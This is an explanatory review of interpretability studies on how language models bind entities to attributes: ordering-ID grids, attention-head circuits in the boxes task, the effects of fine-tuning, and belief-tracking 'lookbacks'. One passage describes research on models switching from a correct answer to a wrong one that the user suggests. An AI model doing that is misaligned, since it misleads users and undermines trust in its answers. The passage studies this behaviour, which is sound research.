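One rank per pair is enough only if each entity has one attribute. When a text gives both the birthplace and the current home of every person, a person's rank leaves two cities to choose from. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, propose that models number the relations as well. They write each fact as a triple (e, r, a) of entity, relation and attribute. They then replace the entity and the relation by their indices ei and ri, the order in which the text introduces them. A text becomes a set of indexed triples:

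{(ei, ri, a₍ei,ri₎)}

For a small example, take "Sean was born in Phoenix and lives in Perm. Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin." The triples are (1, 1, Phoenix), (1, 2, Perm), (2, 1, Austin) and (2, 2, Berlin), which fill a grid:

| | Relation 1: born in | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Entity 1: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Entity 2: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

The texts in the experiments were larger, with three entities, four relations and therefore twelve attributes. They covered five domains, including cities, jobs and family relations. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrote the templates as short narratives, 1,000 for each domain.

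Dai and colleagues took the activation h at each attribute's token from layer 15 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and labeled it with its entity index and relation index. They then fitted a partial least squares regression, which looks for a few directions, called components, in which the activations vary most closely with the labels, and predicts the labels from them. The regression yields a matrix W, and Wh gives an activation's coordinates in the subspace. Two to five components were enough for a nearly perfect fit. When plotted on the first two components, the attributes formed a rough grid, with entity index along one direction and relation index along the other. Activations from Qwen3-8B formed a similar grid.

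Regression recovered the labels 1, 3, 9 and 27, or 1, 5, 30 and 100, almost as well as 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the activations seem to encode the order of the cells rather than particular numbers.

A regression trained on grid labels will tend to produce a grid if the information is present at all, even if the model doesn't use it. In *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, for example, the blogger jackransome used probes to find a neat arrangement of ordering IDs, but interventions showed that it had no causal role. Dai and colleagues therefore moved attributes around the plane and checked whether the model's answers changed. They posed each question as an analogy, such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", which never names the relation, so the model can't answer by matching a phrase such as "lives in".

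They sampled 10,000 points p across the plane and shifted each attribute's activation toward every one:

s = p − Wh

h* = h + α Wᵀs

We can apply this to the Sean and Jose example by assuming that the coordinates are exactly the indices, the rows of W are perpendicular with length 1, and α = 1. "Berlin" starts at Wh = (2, 2). Moving it to the cell for Jose's birthplace, p = (2, 1), requires the shift s = (0, −1). The new activation has coordinates Wh* = Wh + s = (2, 1), and everything outside the plane stays the same. The question still asks for cell (2, 2), but "Berlin" is no longer there, so the model should become less likely to answer "Berlin".

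Across 50 texts, each attribute's logit (its score before softmax) was highest when its activation lay in its own cell, and fell smoothly with distance from the center. The smooth decline resembles Feng and Steinhardt's finding that nearby tags are hard to tell apart. In some domains, certain cells did not appear, which Dai and colleagues attribute to sparse sampling, the restriction to two dimensions and poorly chosen settings.

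As a control, they compared a disturbance within the subspace with one of the same coordinates along random directions:

h* = h + α Wᵀ(Wh), against h* = h + α W_randᵀ(Wh)

As α grew, accuracy fell sharply for the first and changed little or not at all for the second.

These results concern the attributes in the text. Dai and colleagues also propose how the question finds the right cell. In "like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", the model takes the relation index 2 from "Perm" and the entity index 2 from "Jose". It combines them at the last token and retrieves the attribute at (2, 2). To test this, they computed the average step from one index to the next and added it to a token in the question:

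s₍j→j+1₎ = (1/n) Σₖ (W hₖ₍j+1₎ − W hₖ₍j₎)

h*ⱼ = hⱼ + α Wᵀ s₍j→j+1₎

The answer to "like Sean to Phoenix, Jose to?" is "Austin" (2, 1). Adding the step from relation 1 to relation 2 at "Phoenix" should change the answer to "Berlin" (2, 2). In all five domains, such steps lowered the logit of the original answer and raised that of the expected one. Dai and colleagues also steered the entity index at the queried name and either index at the last token. They take the results as support for the same account.

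The relation index mostly follows the relation, numbered by when the text first introduced it, rather than the attribute's position within its sentence. Dai and colleagues kept the first entity's relations in order and shuffled those of the other two, so that a person's home might come before the birthplace. A matrix W fitted to the shuffled texts predicted the indices in the original ones with an R² of around 0.8, where 1 is a perfect prediction. The index could also be recovered, with an R² of around 0.95, in 13 kinds of text where some entities lacked some of the relations.

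The meaning of a relation also affects the tag. One set of texts links Bob to four jobs (coach, editor, guard and student), and some of the relations are similar. For example, he might work as a coach but hate or dislike the other three jobs. Dai and colleagues varied which relations were alike: the first two and the last two, the last three, or the first three. They then measured the cosine similarity between the attributes' coordinates, which is high for vectors that point the same way. In each case, attributes with similar relations formed blocks of high similarity, and a random projection showed the pattern much less clearly. A purely ordinal code would have spaced the relations the same way whatever they meant. In the job texts, however, the groups also differ in sentiment, so the blocks may partly reflect whether Bob likes a job.

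It is less clear whether all domains share one grid. A matrix fitted to one domain often predicted the indices poorly in another. Dai and colleagues got much better predictions after adding a translation vector, the average difference between the two domains' activations for the same cell:

Δ₍ei,ri₎ = average of [h in domain 1 − h in domain 2]

They conclude that the grids differ in location but are related in a consistent way. The improvement is weak evidence for this, because each cell has its own vector. Adding that vector moves the cell's average onto the average of the corresponding cell in the other domain, whatever the two layouts look like. Using one vector for all the cells would be a better test.

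The grid also gives a way to monitor bindings. On the gender-bias task, a probe that read the entity index from the word "male" or "female" was right in 95% of texts that fitted the stereotype and 94% of those that did not. How the model assigns the indices is still unknown.

### Order codes in images

Rank is harder to define in pictures because they have no single reading order. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied five models in which a vision encoder turns an image into a grid of tokens and a language model processes those tokens. They showed the models three colored squares in a row or a column and asked questions such as what color the square to the left of the green one was.

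One experiment tested whether the models use order codes by copying the last token's residual stream, one layer at a time, from a run on another image into the run on the original image. In Qwen2-VL-7B, this had no effect up to layer 19. At layers 20 to 22, the model gave the color in the original image at the position the other question asked about. For example, if the other question was about the third square, the model gave the color of the third square in the original image. From layer 23, it gave the color from the other image. The last token therefore holds the position first and the color at that position only in later layers.

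The information about place comes mainly from the vision encoder. Cui and colleagues trained linear probes to read a square's place from its image tokens, straight after the encoder. The probes were almost perfect on new images. They also gave the same answer for the strip of empty background above and below a square, so the area around the left square was read as "left" too. The models rely on these strips. When Cui and colleagues exchanged the tokens of the left and right squares between images, keeping the colors the same, the answer did not reliably change. When they exchanged the surrounding strips as well, the answer switched to the square on the other side. Saravanan and colleagues had swapped bindings by changing only the patches that showed the objects, but none of their questions were about where an object was.

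The language model can also form order codes itself. Cui and colleagues removed the layout information by replacing each square's tokens with those of a same-colored square alone in the middle of an image, and the background tokens with those of an empty image. Accuracy dropped substantially but stayed above the one-in-three chance level. Under these conditions, exchanging the squares' tokens alone did reverse the answer, at layers 11 to 20. The language model's codes mostly represent relative position, which is similar to rank in a text, while the vision encoder also represents absolute position.

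Strengthening the encoder's signal corrected errors on real photographs. Cui and colleagues added the probes' directions to every image token in 2,687 photographs from COCO, a standard image collection, and asked the models how two objects were placed relative to each other. Accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.82 in Qwen2-VL-2B and from 0.53 to 0.72 in Gemma-3-4B. The change corrected 54.5% of Qwen's errors and 40.2% of Gemma's, compared with 13.1% and 9.6% for random directions. Choosing the strength of the change separately for each photograph inflates these figures, but the gains persisted when Cui and colleagues chose it on one set of images and tested it on another. Directions learned from horizontal arrangements corrected 33% of the errors about vertical ones, and directions learned from vertical arrangements corrected 35%, so the two axes seem to share part of their order code.

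## The attention heads that fetch the bound item, and what fine-tuning changes

A tag or an order code can affect the answer only if the model uses it to find the right item and copy that item to the end of the text. Attention heads do this copying. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads and LLaMA-13B has 1,600, so researchers need a way to find the ones involved.

### Searching by what a component should respond to

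Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, searched LLaMA-13B for the components that retrieve a variable's value. Their texts assign numbers to x and y and then ask for the sum or the difference. They supposed that some components copy x's number to the last token, where the model combines it with y's. The output of such a component should change when x's number changes, but not when a plus becomes a minus. Davies and colleagues call requirements like these desiderata, and write each as a set of triples: an original text, an alternate text and a target answer. For example:

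| Desideratum | Original text | Alternate text | Target after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value dependence | x = 52, y = 31, x + y = | x = 12, y = 31, x + y = | 43, the alternate answer |
| Operation invariance | x = 52, y = 31, x + y = | x = 52, y = 31, x − y = | 83, the original answer |

The search, called desiderata-based masking, then has four steps:

1. List the candidates. Here they were all the heads and all 40 MLPs (the components that work on each position separately), 1,640 in total. Only their contributions to the last token counted.
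2. Give each candidate i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. While the model processes the original text, replace the candidate's activation vᵢ with a blend of vᵢ and its activation on the alternate text, vᵢ′:

   wᵢ vᵢ + (1 − wᵢ) vᵢ′

3. Adjust all the weights together by gradient descent to move the answers toward their targets. A penalty on patching keeps most weights at 1, which leaves those components alone.
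4. Round each weight to 0 or 1. The components with weight 0 are the result.

Ordinary interchange interventions test one component at a time and can miss components that have an effect only in combination. Adjusting the weights together avoids this and is much faster than trying every combination.

The search selected nine heads, in layers 11 to 19, and one MLP. The table shows how well they met the two desiderata on new texts. The search used only addition and subtraction, so the multiplication columns show whether the result carries over to a new operation. Davies and colleagues scored only the first digit of each answer, which is probably why the unpatched model sometimes matched the alternate answer.

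| Components patched | Value dependence (+, −) | Operation invariance (+, −) | Value dependence (×) | Operation invariance (+, ×) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 91% | 11% | 93% |
| Ten found with value dependence alone | 93% | 11% | 82% | 13% |
| Ten found with both desiderata | 84% | 82% | 84% | 91% |

The middle row shows why one desideratum was not enough. With value dependence alone, the search selected ten MLPs, nearly all in late layers. These probably write the finished result of the calculation. Patching them changes the answer when x changes, but also when the operation changes.

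The ten components in the last row seem to deliver x's number before the model calculates with it, but neither desideratum tests how they find that number. If x always came first, a head that copied the first number in the text would meet both desiderata.

### Four groups of heads in the boxes task

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) traced the whole mechanism LLaMA-7B uses to produce the answer. They used the boxes task without operations, with seven boxes labeled with random letters. Each object came before its box, as in "The apple is in Box F", but the question had the form "Box F contains the". The model therefore couldn't answer by finding an earlier copy of the question and repeating the next word.

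Path patching with altered letters, objects and questions identified four groups of heads, named A to D working backward from the answer. A group can affect the heads that receive its output by changing their values, which alters what they copy, or their queries, which alters where they attend.

| Group | Where it acts | What it reads | What it writes | Where the output goes | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
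| D, Structure Readers | The queried letter in the list | The clause around that letter | Unknown | Values of Group C | 5 |
| C, Position Detectors | The letter in the question | The same letter in the list | The object's position | Values of Group B | 20 |
| B, Position Transmitters | The last token | The letter in the question | The object's position | Queries of Group A | 7 |
| A, Value Fetchers | The last token | The right object | The object | The model's answer | 40 |

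Take a text that puts an apple in Box F, a computer in Box Q and a document in Box X, lists four more pairs and ends with "Box Q contains the". The model would process it as follows:

1. At the "Q" in the list, Group D attends to "the computer is in Box Q" and gathers information about that clause.
2. At the "Q" in the question, Group C attends back to the first "Q". It picks up what Group D left there and writes a code that amounts to "second".
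3. At the final "the", Group B attends to the "Q" in the question and copies the code.
4. The code enters the queries of Group A, also at the final "the". These heads now attend most strongly to "computer" and copy it into the answer.

Group A takes the object directly from the object's own token. Groups C and B could have carried "computer" itself to the end instead, since the first "Q" comes after "computer" and its vector could have contained the object. In a separate test that supports this route, Prakash and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to a chosen earlier token in every layer, then lifted the block one layer at a time. The early layers needed access to the letter in the question, and the later layers needed access to the correct object. Blocking a random token did no harm.

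Path patching ranks heads but gives no cutoff. Prakash and colleagues kept 90 heads, then removed those that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's accuracy, leaving 72. A head that acts at two positions counts twice, and one head in layer 11 belongs to three of the groups. To test the circuit, they replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over many texts, and left the MLPs unchanged. The circuit answered 66% of 500 questions correctly, the same as the full model, while random circuits of the same size got almost none right. Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

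The 72 heads are therefore enough to match the full model's accuracy, but other heads contribute too. When Prakash and colleagues removed Group B, the circuit's accuracy fell to 2% but the full model's fell only to 23%. Without Group A, the figures were 0% and 19%. Some heads outside the circuit may be backups that become active only when others are missing. Removing Group D lowered the full model's accuracy only to 58%, so other heads may also perform much of that group's function.

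### Position, not the object or the letter

Prakash and colleagues applied desiderata-based masking within each group of attention heads to find out what the group passes on. In a shortened example, the original text puts the document in Box X, the pot in Box Y and the cross in Box Z, and ends with a question about Box X. The alternate text puts the book in Box A, the cup in Box B and the computer in Box C, and its final question depends on the hypothesis being tested.

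| What the heads might carry | Question in the alternate text | Expected answer after patching |
|---|---|---|
| The object | Box B contains the | cup |
| The letter | Box Y contains the | pot |
| The position | Box C contains the | cross |

The last row is the most informative. The computer is third in its list and the cross is third in the original, so heads that carry the position "third" should lead the model to answer "cross", which is not the answer to either text on its own.

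The masks selected all 40 heads in Group A as carrying the object. They selected five of the seven heads in Group B and 14 of the 20 in Group C as carrying the position. Interventions on new texts confirmed this division. Group D had little effect in any of the three tests, so Prakash and colleagues named it after the tokens it attends to.

Such a name is only a guess at what the heads do. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) examined name–city binding in Pythia 1B. A screen for binding heads picked out five that attended almost as much to the wrong city as to the right one. They mainly attended to the start of the text, as heads often do when they have nothing to fetch.

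Prakash and colleagues also tested what "position" means here. They altered the alternate text, patched the Position Transmitters, and measured how often the model gave the object at the matching place. The rate was 35% with extra words at the start, 38% with extra words between an object and its box, and 38% with missing commas. It fell to 25% when they added an object–box pair at the start but left it out when counting places, and to 20% when the text mentioned three more boxes before the right pair. The position these heads carry therefore seems to be a count of boxes or pairs rather than tokens, much like the ordering ID that Dai and colleagues found.

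The wording of the pair also mattered. Accuracy was only 16% when the relevant clause read "Box C contains the disk" instead of "the disk is in Box C", and 18% when the object was "not in" its box. Prakash and colleagues speculate that the model numbers the pairs and also tracks how each object relates to its box, which would fit the later evidence for a grid of entities and relations. But even the best score was 38%, so the patched heads can't be the only source of the position.

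In later work on state changes, Tang and colleagues name four groups of heads after this circuit, and research on characters' beliefs describes similar retrievals as lookbacks. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), who include several of the original researchers, re-examined the circuit in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They had an automated system built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 run experiments on each head, and it found several Value Fetchers that did not consistently behave as their name implies.

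The grouping itself did better in a test that doesn't depend on the names. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. Haklay and colleagues swapped every pair of heads, measured the effect, and scored whether heads were more interchangeable within their group than across groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, the four groups scored 0.17, random groups −0.24, and the automated system's own groups −0.13 on average, so the four groups seem to be real, though not sharply separated.

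### Does the same circuit survive fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on narrower data. Prakash and colleagues compared LLaMA-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on conversations that users shared. Goat-7B was fine-tuned on arithmetic problems with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. Prakash and colleagues trained FLoat-7B on the same arithmetic problems without LoRA. None of this data was about boxes, but fine-tuning on arithmetic improved accuracy on the boxes task by 16 points.

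They then kept only LLaMA-7B's 72 heads in each model, without any adjustment.

| Model | Further training | Full model | LLaMA-7B's circuit | Share of accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% | 88% |

The old circuit therefore still works in all three models. In Goat and FLoat, it is more accurate than the full LLaMA-7B model, though less accurate than the full Goat and FLoat models.

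Prakash and colleagues next searched Goat and FLoat separately for circuits. Each model's circuit had 175 heads, in four groups with the same roles as before. Each new circuit contains 54 of the original 72 heads, and 13 of the 18 missing ones are Value Fetchers. They describe the new circuits as approximately containing the old one and conclude that fine-tuning added components, but the overlap is looser than that description suggests.

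It is also doubtful that fine-tuning recruited a hundred new heads. The size of a circuit depends partly on how many heads researchers admit before pruning, and Prakash and colleagues admitted 200 for Goat and FLoat but 90 for LLaMA-7B. For Group D, they admitted 40 for Goat and FLoat and five for LLaMA-7B. The extra heads may also have been useful before fine-tuning. When the researchers kept only Goat's 175 heads in LLaMA-7B, its accuracy rose from 66% to 77%. They suspect that some of the removed heads had been hurting accuracy. If so, part of Goat's improvement may come from suppressing harmful heads rather than adding helpful ones.

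### Patching from one model into another

To locate the improvement, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. An ordinary interchange intervention uses one model and two texts. This method uses two models and one text:

1. Run Goat on a text about boxes and save the outputs of one group of heads.
2. Run LLaMA-7B on the same text.
3. Replace the outputs of the same heads in LLaMA-7B with those saved from Goat.
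4. Check whether LLaMA-7B now answers more accurately.

Patching the Value Fetchers' activations from a fine-tuned model into LLaMA-7B raised its accuracy to the level of the fine-tuned models, and patching the Position Transmitters' activations also raised it substantially. The results were similar with FLoat. Two unrelated models would probably encode the same information in different directions, so patching between them would produce nonsense. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have kept the code that these heads use, and improved both the position signal and the final copying.

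Patching Goat's Value Fetcher outputs into LLaMA-7B does not isolate changes in those heads, because the outputs also depend on everything that happened earlier in Goat, including the better position signal in the heads' queries. The heads' own weights may hardly have changed. They also write the object into the answer, so patching their outputs comes close to inserting Goat's answer into LLaMA-7B. The result for the Position Transmitters is more informative, because LLaMA-7B's own Value Fetchers still had to use the patched signal to find the object.

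Prakash and colleagues use "enhances existing mechanisms" to mean that the fine-tuned models find the answer by the same steps, using groups of heads with the same roles, but carry out those steps more accurately. The description still holds if the fine-tuned models use additional heads, as long as those heads do the same jobs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites the result, along with others, as a sign that current fine-tuning mostly makes shallow edits. If so, training a model to refuse harmful requests might be easy to undo.

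Three fine-tuned versions of one 7B model are a narrow basis for a general claim. Vicuna gained only one point, so there was little improvement to explain, and the two models that did improve had the same training data. LLaMA-7B was already far above chance, so it had a working mechanism for fine-tuning to enhance. The experiments don't cover base models that lack the ability, text that changes the contents of the boxes, or reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Prakash and colleagues say that more tasks and models are needed to tell whether the result is typical.

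### Later studies of how fine-tuning alters circuits

The claim has held up best on another task that the base model could already do. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, to complete sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to". The answer is the name that appears only once. After three passes through the data, the model's logit for the right name was 11.6 higher than its logit for the repeated name. The original circuit's heads accounted for all but about 2 of that 11.6.

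Chhabra and colleagues found that fine-tuning made the original heads better at their functions and led new heads to perform the same functions. For instance, one former backup head now copied the right name directly. Fine-tuning also strengthened heads in the circuit that lower the right name's logit, even though these heads seem to hurt performance.

The findings differ when the base model starts out poor at the task. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose arithmetic tasks for this reason in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*. Fine-tuning raised Pythia-1.4B's accuracy on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300 from 18% to 79%. The circuits kept most of their components, but the connections between components changed two to three times as much as the components did. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits mainly by changing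 these connections, and they contrast this with the findings of Prakash and colleagues.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. Prakash and colleagues compared heads and the roles of groups of heads, and a group could keep its role while many of its individual connections changed. A different set of connections also doesn't have to mean a different mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) searched for the circuits that Pythia models use to copy sequences of common and rare words. The circuits differed in structure between frequency ranges, but connections found for one range were 81–97% as effective in the others. Similar caution applies to lists of heads, including the 72 and 175 in the boxes task.

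Fine-tuning can also concentrate a task on fewer components instead of spreading it over more heads. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, did this in 23 of 32 cases. Those models were tested on the same task they were trained on, whereas Goat was trained on arithmetic and improved at tracking what each box contains.

The training method also seems to matter. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that further training added new heads to the circuits for mathematical reasoning, but reinforcement learning added far fewer than supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning also seems to preserve existing heads better. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that after Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained to answer science questions, in most layers reinforcement learning had kept more of the original circuit's heads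 than it lost, while supervised fine-tuning had lost heads in every layer. Vicuna, Goat and FLoat were all trained with supervised fine-tuning.

Few of these studies concern entities and attributes. The closest, *Entity Tracking in Small Language Models* (Jeon and Strube, 2025), found that fine-tuning with a memory-saving form of LoRA made small models attend more to words about entities and greatly improved their performance on entity tasks. This fits the idea that fine-tuning helps heads attend to the right words, but it doesn't prove that the higher attention caused the improvement.

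Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, tested this kind of cause directly in newer models, but for a different behavior, switching away from a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. In three models, eight heads accounted for 69–92% of these switches across four kinds of hint. Copying the base model's query and output weights for such heads into the fine-tuned model hardly changed how often it switched, so those weights did not explain the difference between the two models.

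Gupta and colleagues then compared Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B before and after their last stage of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, which had made the models more responsive to hints. They swapped only the attention patterns of six middle layers, so each version attended to the tokens the other would have attended to but otherwise used its own weights. This moved each version's response to a suggested answer 61–73% of the way to the other's. Swapping random sets of layers that excluded the relevant heads moved it less than 30%. The same swap between LLaMA-7B and Goat could show whether Goat's Value Fetchers improved because they attend to the right object more reliably or because they copy it more strongly.

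## Lookbacks: how models retrieve what a character believes

In the boxes circuit, some heads bring a position code to the last token, and the Value Fetchers use that code to find the object and copy it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, several of whom had traced that circuit, found the same pattern in larger models that answered questions about what characters in a story believe (*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, 2025). They call it a lookback.

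### Pointer, address and payload

A lookback starts at a source token, which holds some reference information, such as an ordering ID. Attention heads copy this information to two places:

1. One copy, the address, goes to the recalled token. It sits there beside the payload, which is whatever the model may need later.
2. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the lookback token, which comes later in the text.
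3. A head at the lookback token turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key. The two match because they come from the same source.
4. The head copies the payload from the recalled token to the lookback token. This last step is called dereferencing the pointer.

In terms of the attention formula, and ignoring everything else in the two residual streams:

score ≈ (W_q · pointer) · (W_k · address)

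copied information ≈ W_o W_v · payload

Here W_v produces the values, and W_o is the head's final linear map. The pointer and the address don't have to be identical vectors, as long as they produce a high attention score after W_q and W_k transform them.

Prakash and colleagues distinguish lookbacks from induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated text. An induction head relies on information that passes from one token to the next, while in a lookback the same information goes both to the token that holds the payload and to the token where the payload will be used.

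They also suggest why training would produce lookbacks. A question cannot affect the vectors of the story before it, so without lookbacks the model would have to work out the answer to every possible question in advance. It is more efficient to store each potentially useful item next to an address and build a pointer only when a question requires one.

Models may also use lookbacks outside stories about beliefs. Tang and colleagues hypothesize that a similar lookback retrieves an object described as being in a box. *Mixing Mechanisms* describes another kind of pointer, which originates at the answer itself.

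### Stories about who knows what

Prakash and colleagues built a dataset called CausalToM, where "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want or know. Each story has two characters, two objects and two states. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, so the states are beer and coffee.

The prompt says that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe, and instructs the model to answer "unknown" if a character has no belief. Some stories also state who can observe whom. The table gives the right answers when the story has no such statement and when it states that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla cannot observe Bob's.

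| Question | No statement | Bob can observe Carla |
|---|---|---|
| What does Bob believe the bottle contains? | beer | beer |
| What does Bob believe the cup contains? | unknown | coffee |
| What does Carla believe the cup contains? | coffee | coffee |
| What does Carla believe the bottle contains? | unknown | unknown |

A model that only recalled the contents of the cup would answer "coffee" no matter which character the question was about. Recall fails even more clearly in the classic false-belief test for children, in which one character puts an object somewhere and leaves, another moves it, and the child has to say where the first character thinks it is. The object's current location is the wrong answer, so the child has to separate the character's belief from the facts. CausalToM is simpler because nobody changes the contents of a container once it is full. A character may not know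 what a container holds, but never has a false belief about it.

Existing tests were unsuitable because most were too hard for the models and because interchange interventions need pairs of stories that differ in only one detail. In one story from another dataset, for example, someone opens a gate and water floods out. If the gate stays closed in the second version, the rest of the story no longer makes sense.

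Even these simple stories were difficult for many models. Of the 15 that Prakash and colleagues tested, only three scored above 80% both with and without visibility statements. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 92% with the statements and 95% without them, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct 97% and 88%, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 91% and 96%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 31% and 72%.

Prakash and colleagues proposed an algorithm for stories without visibility statements and wrote it as a short program. It numbers the characters, objects and states in order of appearance, then finds the answer with two lookbacks. To test it, they made the same replacement in the program and in the language model, and measured how often the two gave the same answer, which is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories that the model answered correctly, and repeated the replacement at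 every layer. The layer numbers below are for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers.

### The binding lookback

The binding lookback uses the character and object in the question to retrieve the ordering ID of the right drink. At the token "coffee", the address consists of the ordering IDs of Carla and the cup, and the payload is the ordering ID of the coffee. The pointer consists of the ordering IDs of the character and object in the question. It forms at their tokens and then moves to the last token, the colon after "Answer".

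To find the address and payload, Prakash and colleagues used two versions of the same story:

- **Original:** Bob fills the bottle with beer, then Carla fills the cup with coffee.
- **Counterfactual:** Carla fills the cup with coffee, then Bob fills the bottle with beer.

Both stories end with the question of what Carla believes the cup contains, and the answer to both is "coffee". The researchers replaced the vector at "beer" in the original story with the vector at "beer" in the counterfactual, and did the same for "coffee". The words stayed the same, but their order codes changed, so "beer" now had the codes of the second character, object and drink. The question still pointed to the second character and the second object, so the algorithm predicts "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The model's answers agreed best with this prediction when the vectors were replaced at layers 33 to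 38. The first version of the paper used a subspace of just 14 dimensions for the same swap.

Prakash and colleagues next looked for the source. They kept the original story but used a new counterfactual, in which Carla first filled the cup with tea and then Bob filled the bottle with water. They replaced the vectors at the characters and objects with those from the counterfactual, which made Carla and the cup first instead of second. They also froze the vectors at the drinks, so the addresses there kept the old order. The pointer now led to the first drink, and the model answered "beer" when the replacement reached layers 20 to 34.

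With the drinks left unfrozen, the answer did not reliably switch to "beer". The algorithm predicts this if the IDs go to two places, because the address and the pointer then change together and still match. The control is good evidence for a lookback, since we would not expect this result from a model that used the IDs in only one of these places.

Prakash and colleagues also changed only the character's order ID in the question. In the story with tea and water, Carla comes first and has no belief about Bob's bottle, so the right answer is "unknown". They replaced the vector at "Carla" in the question with one from a story in which she came second. The pointer then combined the second character with the second object, and the model answered "water", which is what Bob believes.

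The proposed program doesn't explain how the model answers "unknown" when the question combines Carla with the bottle. No address matches the pointer in that case, and the program has no step that produces this answer, so some other component must detect the failed match or supply a default.

### The answer lookback

The binding lookback brings the drink's ordering ID to the last token, the colon, and the answer lookback uses this ID to retrieve the word for the drink. In the answer lookback, the pointer is the ID at the colon, the address is the copy of the ID at the drink's own token, and the payload is the word.

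Prakash and colleagues again used the original story with beer and coffee and the counterfactual with tea and water. Both asked what Carla believes the cup contains. The right answer was "coffee", the second drink, in the original, and "tea", the first drink, in the counterfactual. They replaced the vector at the colon, one layer at a time:

| Layers | Model's answer | What the vector at the colon holds |
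|---|---|---|
| 34–52 | beer | A code for the first drink |
| After 56 | tea | The word from the counterfactual |

"Beer" is not the right answer to either story, just as "cross" was not in the boxes task, so the transplanted vector must have contained something like "first" rather than the word itself. After layer 56, the model gave the counterfactual's answer in all 80 cases, whether Prakash and colleagues replaced the whole vector or only the subspace they had identified. The answer lookback therefore takes place at about layers 52 to 56.

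The model's weights are consistent with this. The heads whose query matrices aligned best with the pointer's subspace were in later layers, as were the heads whose value matrices aligned best with the payload's subspace. This alignment is weaker evidence than an intervention because it does not show that the heads affect the answer.

The experiment does not show whether the code at the colon is the drink's own ID. In these stories the first character always fills the first object with the first drink, so the three IDs in a triple always agree. The replacement would also give "beer" if the colon still held the IDs of the character and object, and a single lookback led from them straight to the word. Stories that mention the drinks in a different order from the characters could distinguish these two possibilities.

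### The visibility lookback

If Carla can see Bob's actions, she should also know what is in his bottle. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model uses a third lookback to work this out. While processing the sentence about who can observe whom, the model forms a visibility ID, a code for the relation between the observing and the observed character. One copy stays in that sentence as the address, and another goes to the tokens that follow as the pointer. The payload carries information about the observed character.

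In the original story for this test, Carla fills a cup with beer and Bob fills a bottle with coffee, and neither can observe the other. In the counterfactual story, the drinks are tea and water, and Carla can observe Bob. The question for both stories is what Carla believes the bottle contains. The answer for the original is "unknown", but it should change to "coffee" if the visibility information is successfully transferred from the counterfactual.

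- Replacing the vectors at the visibility sentences worked at layers 10 to 23.
- Replacing those at the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31.
- Replacing both sets worked from layer 10 onward.

Between layers 24 and 31, replacing either set alone was not enough. Prakash and colleagues' explanation is that the visibility ID has by then split into two copies, an address and a pointer, so replacing only one leaves it mismatched with the other.

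This is weaker evidence than the results for the other two lookbacks, because ordinary copying over several layers could leave the same gap. If the visibility sentence were replaced halfway through, some of its information would already have been copied. If the question were replaced instead, the rest would still be copied from the old sentence. In the binding lookback experiment, freezing the drinks' representations separated the address from the pointer, but this experiment has no equivalent control.

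The payload is also uncertain. Prakash and colleagues applied the attention-blocking test from the boxes task to the second visibility sentence. Blocking that sentence's access to the sentence about the observed character's action, to the first visibility sentence, or to both reduced accuracy. They suspect that the payload is the observed character's ordering ID, which the model could use to find the drink. With only two characters, they could not distinguish this from other possibilities.

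### Other stories and other models

Prakash and colleagues looked for the same lookbacks in BigToM, an existing benchmark with more varied stories that include false beliefs. In one pair, the right answer to the original was "almond milk", the second of two states, and the right answer to an unrelated counterfactual was "thrilling plot", the first. Replacing the vector at the last token first changed the answer to "oat milk", the other state in the original story, and in later layers to "thrilling plot". The layers were close to those for CausalToM:

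| Replacement in Llama-3-70B-Instruct | CausalToM | BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| Last token, switching to the other state in the story | 34–52 | 33–51 |
| Last token, bringing in the other story's answer | after 56 | after 59 |
| Visibility sentences only | 10–23 | up to 17 |
| Question only | after 31 | after 26 |

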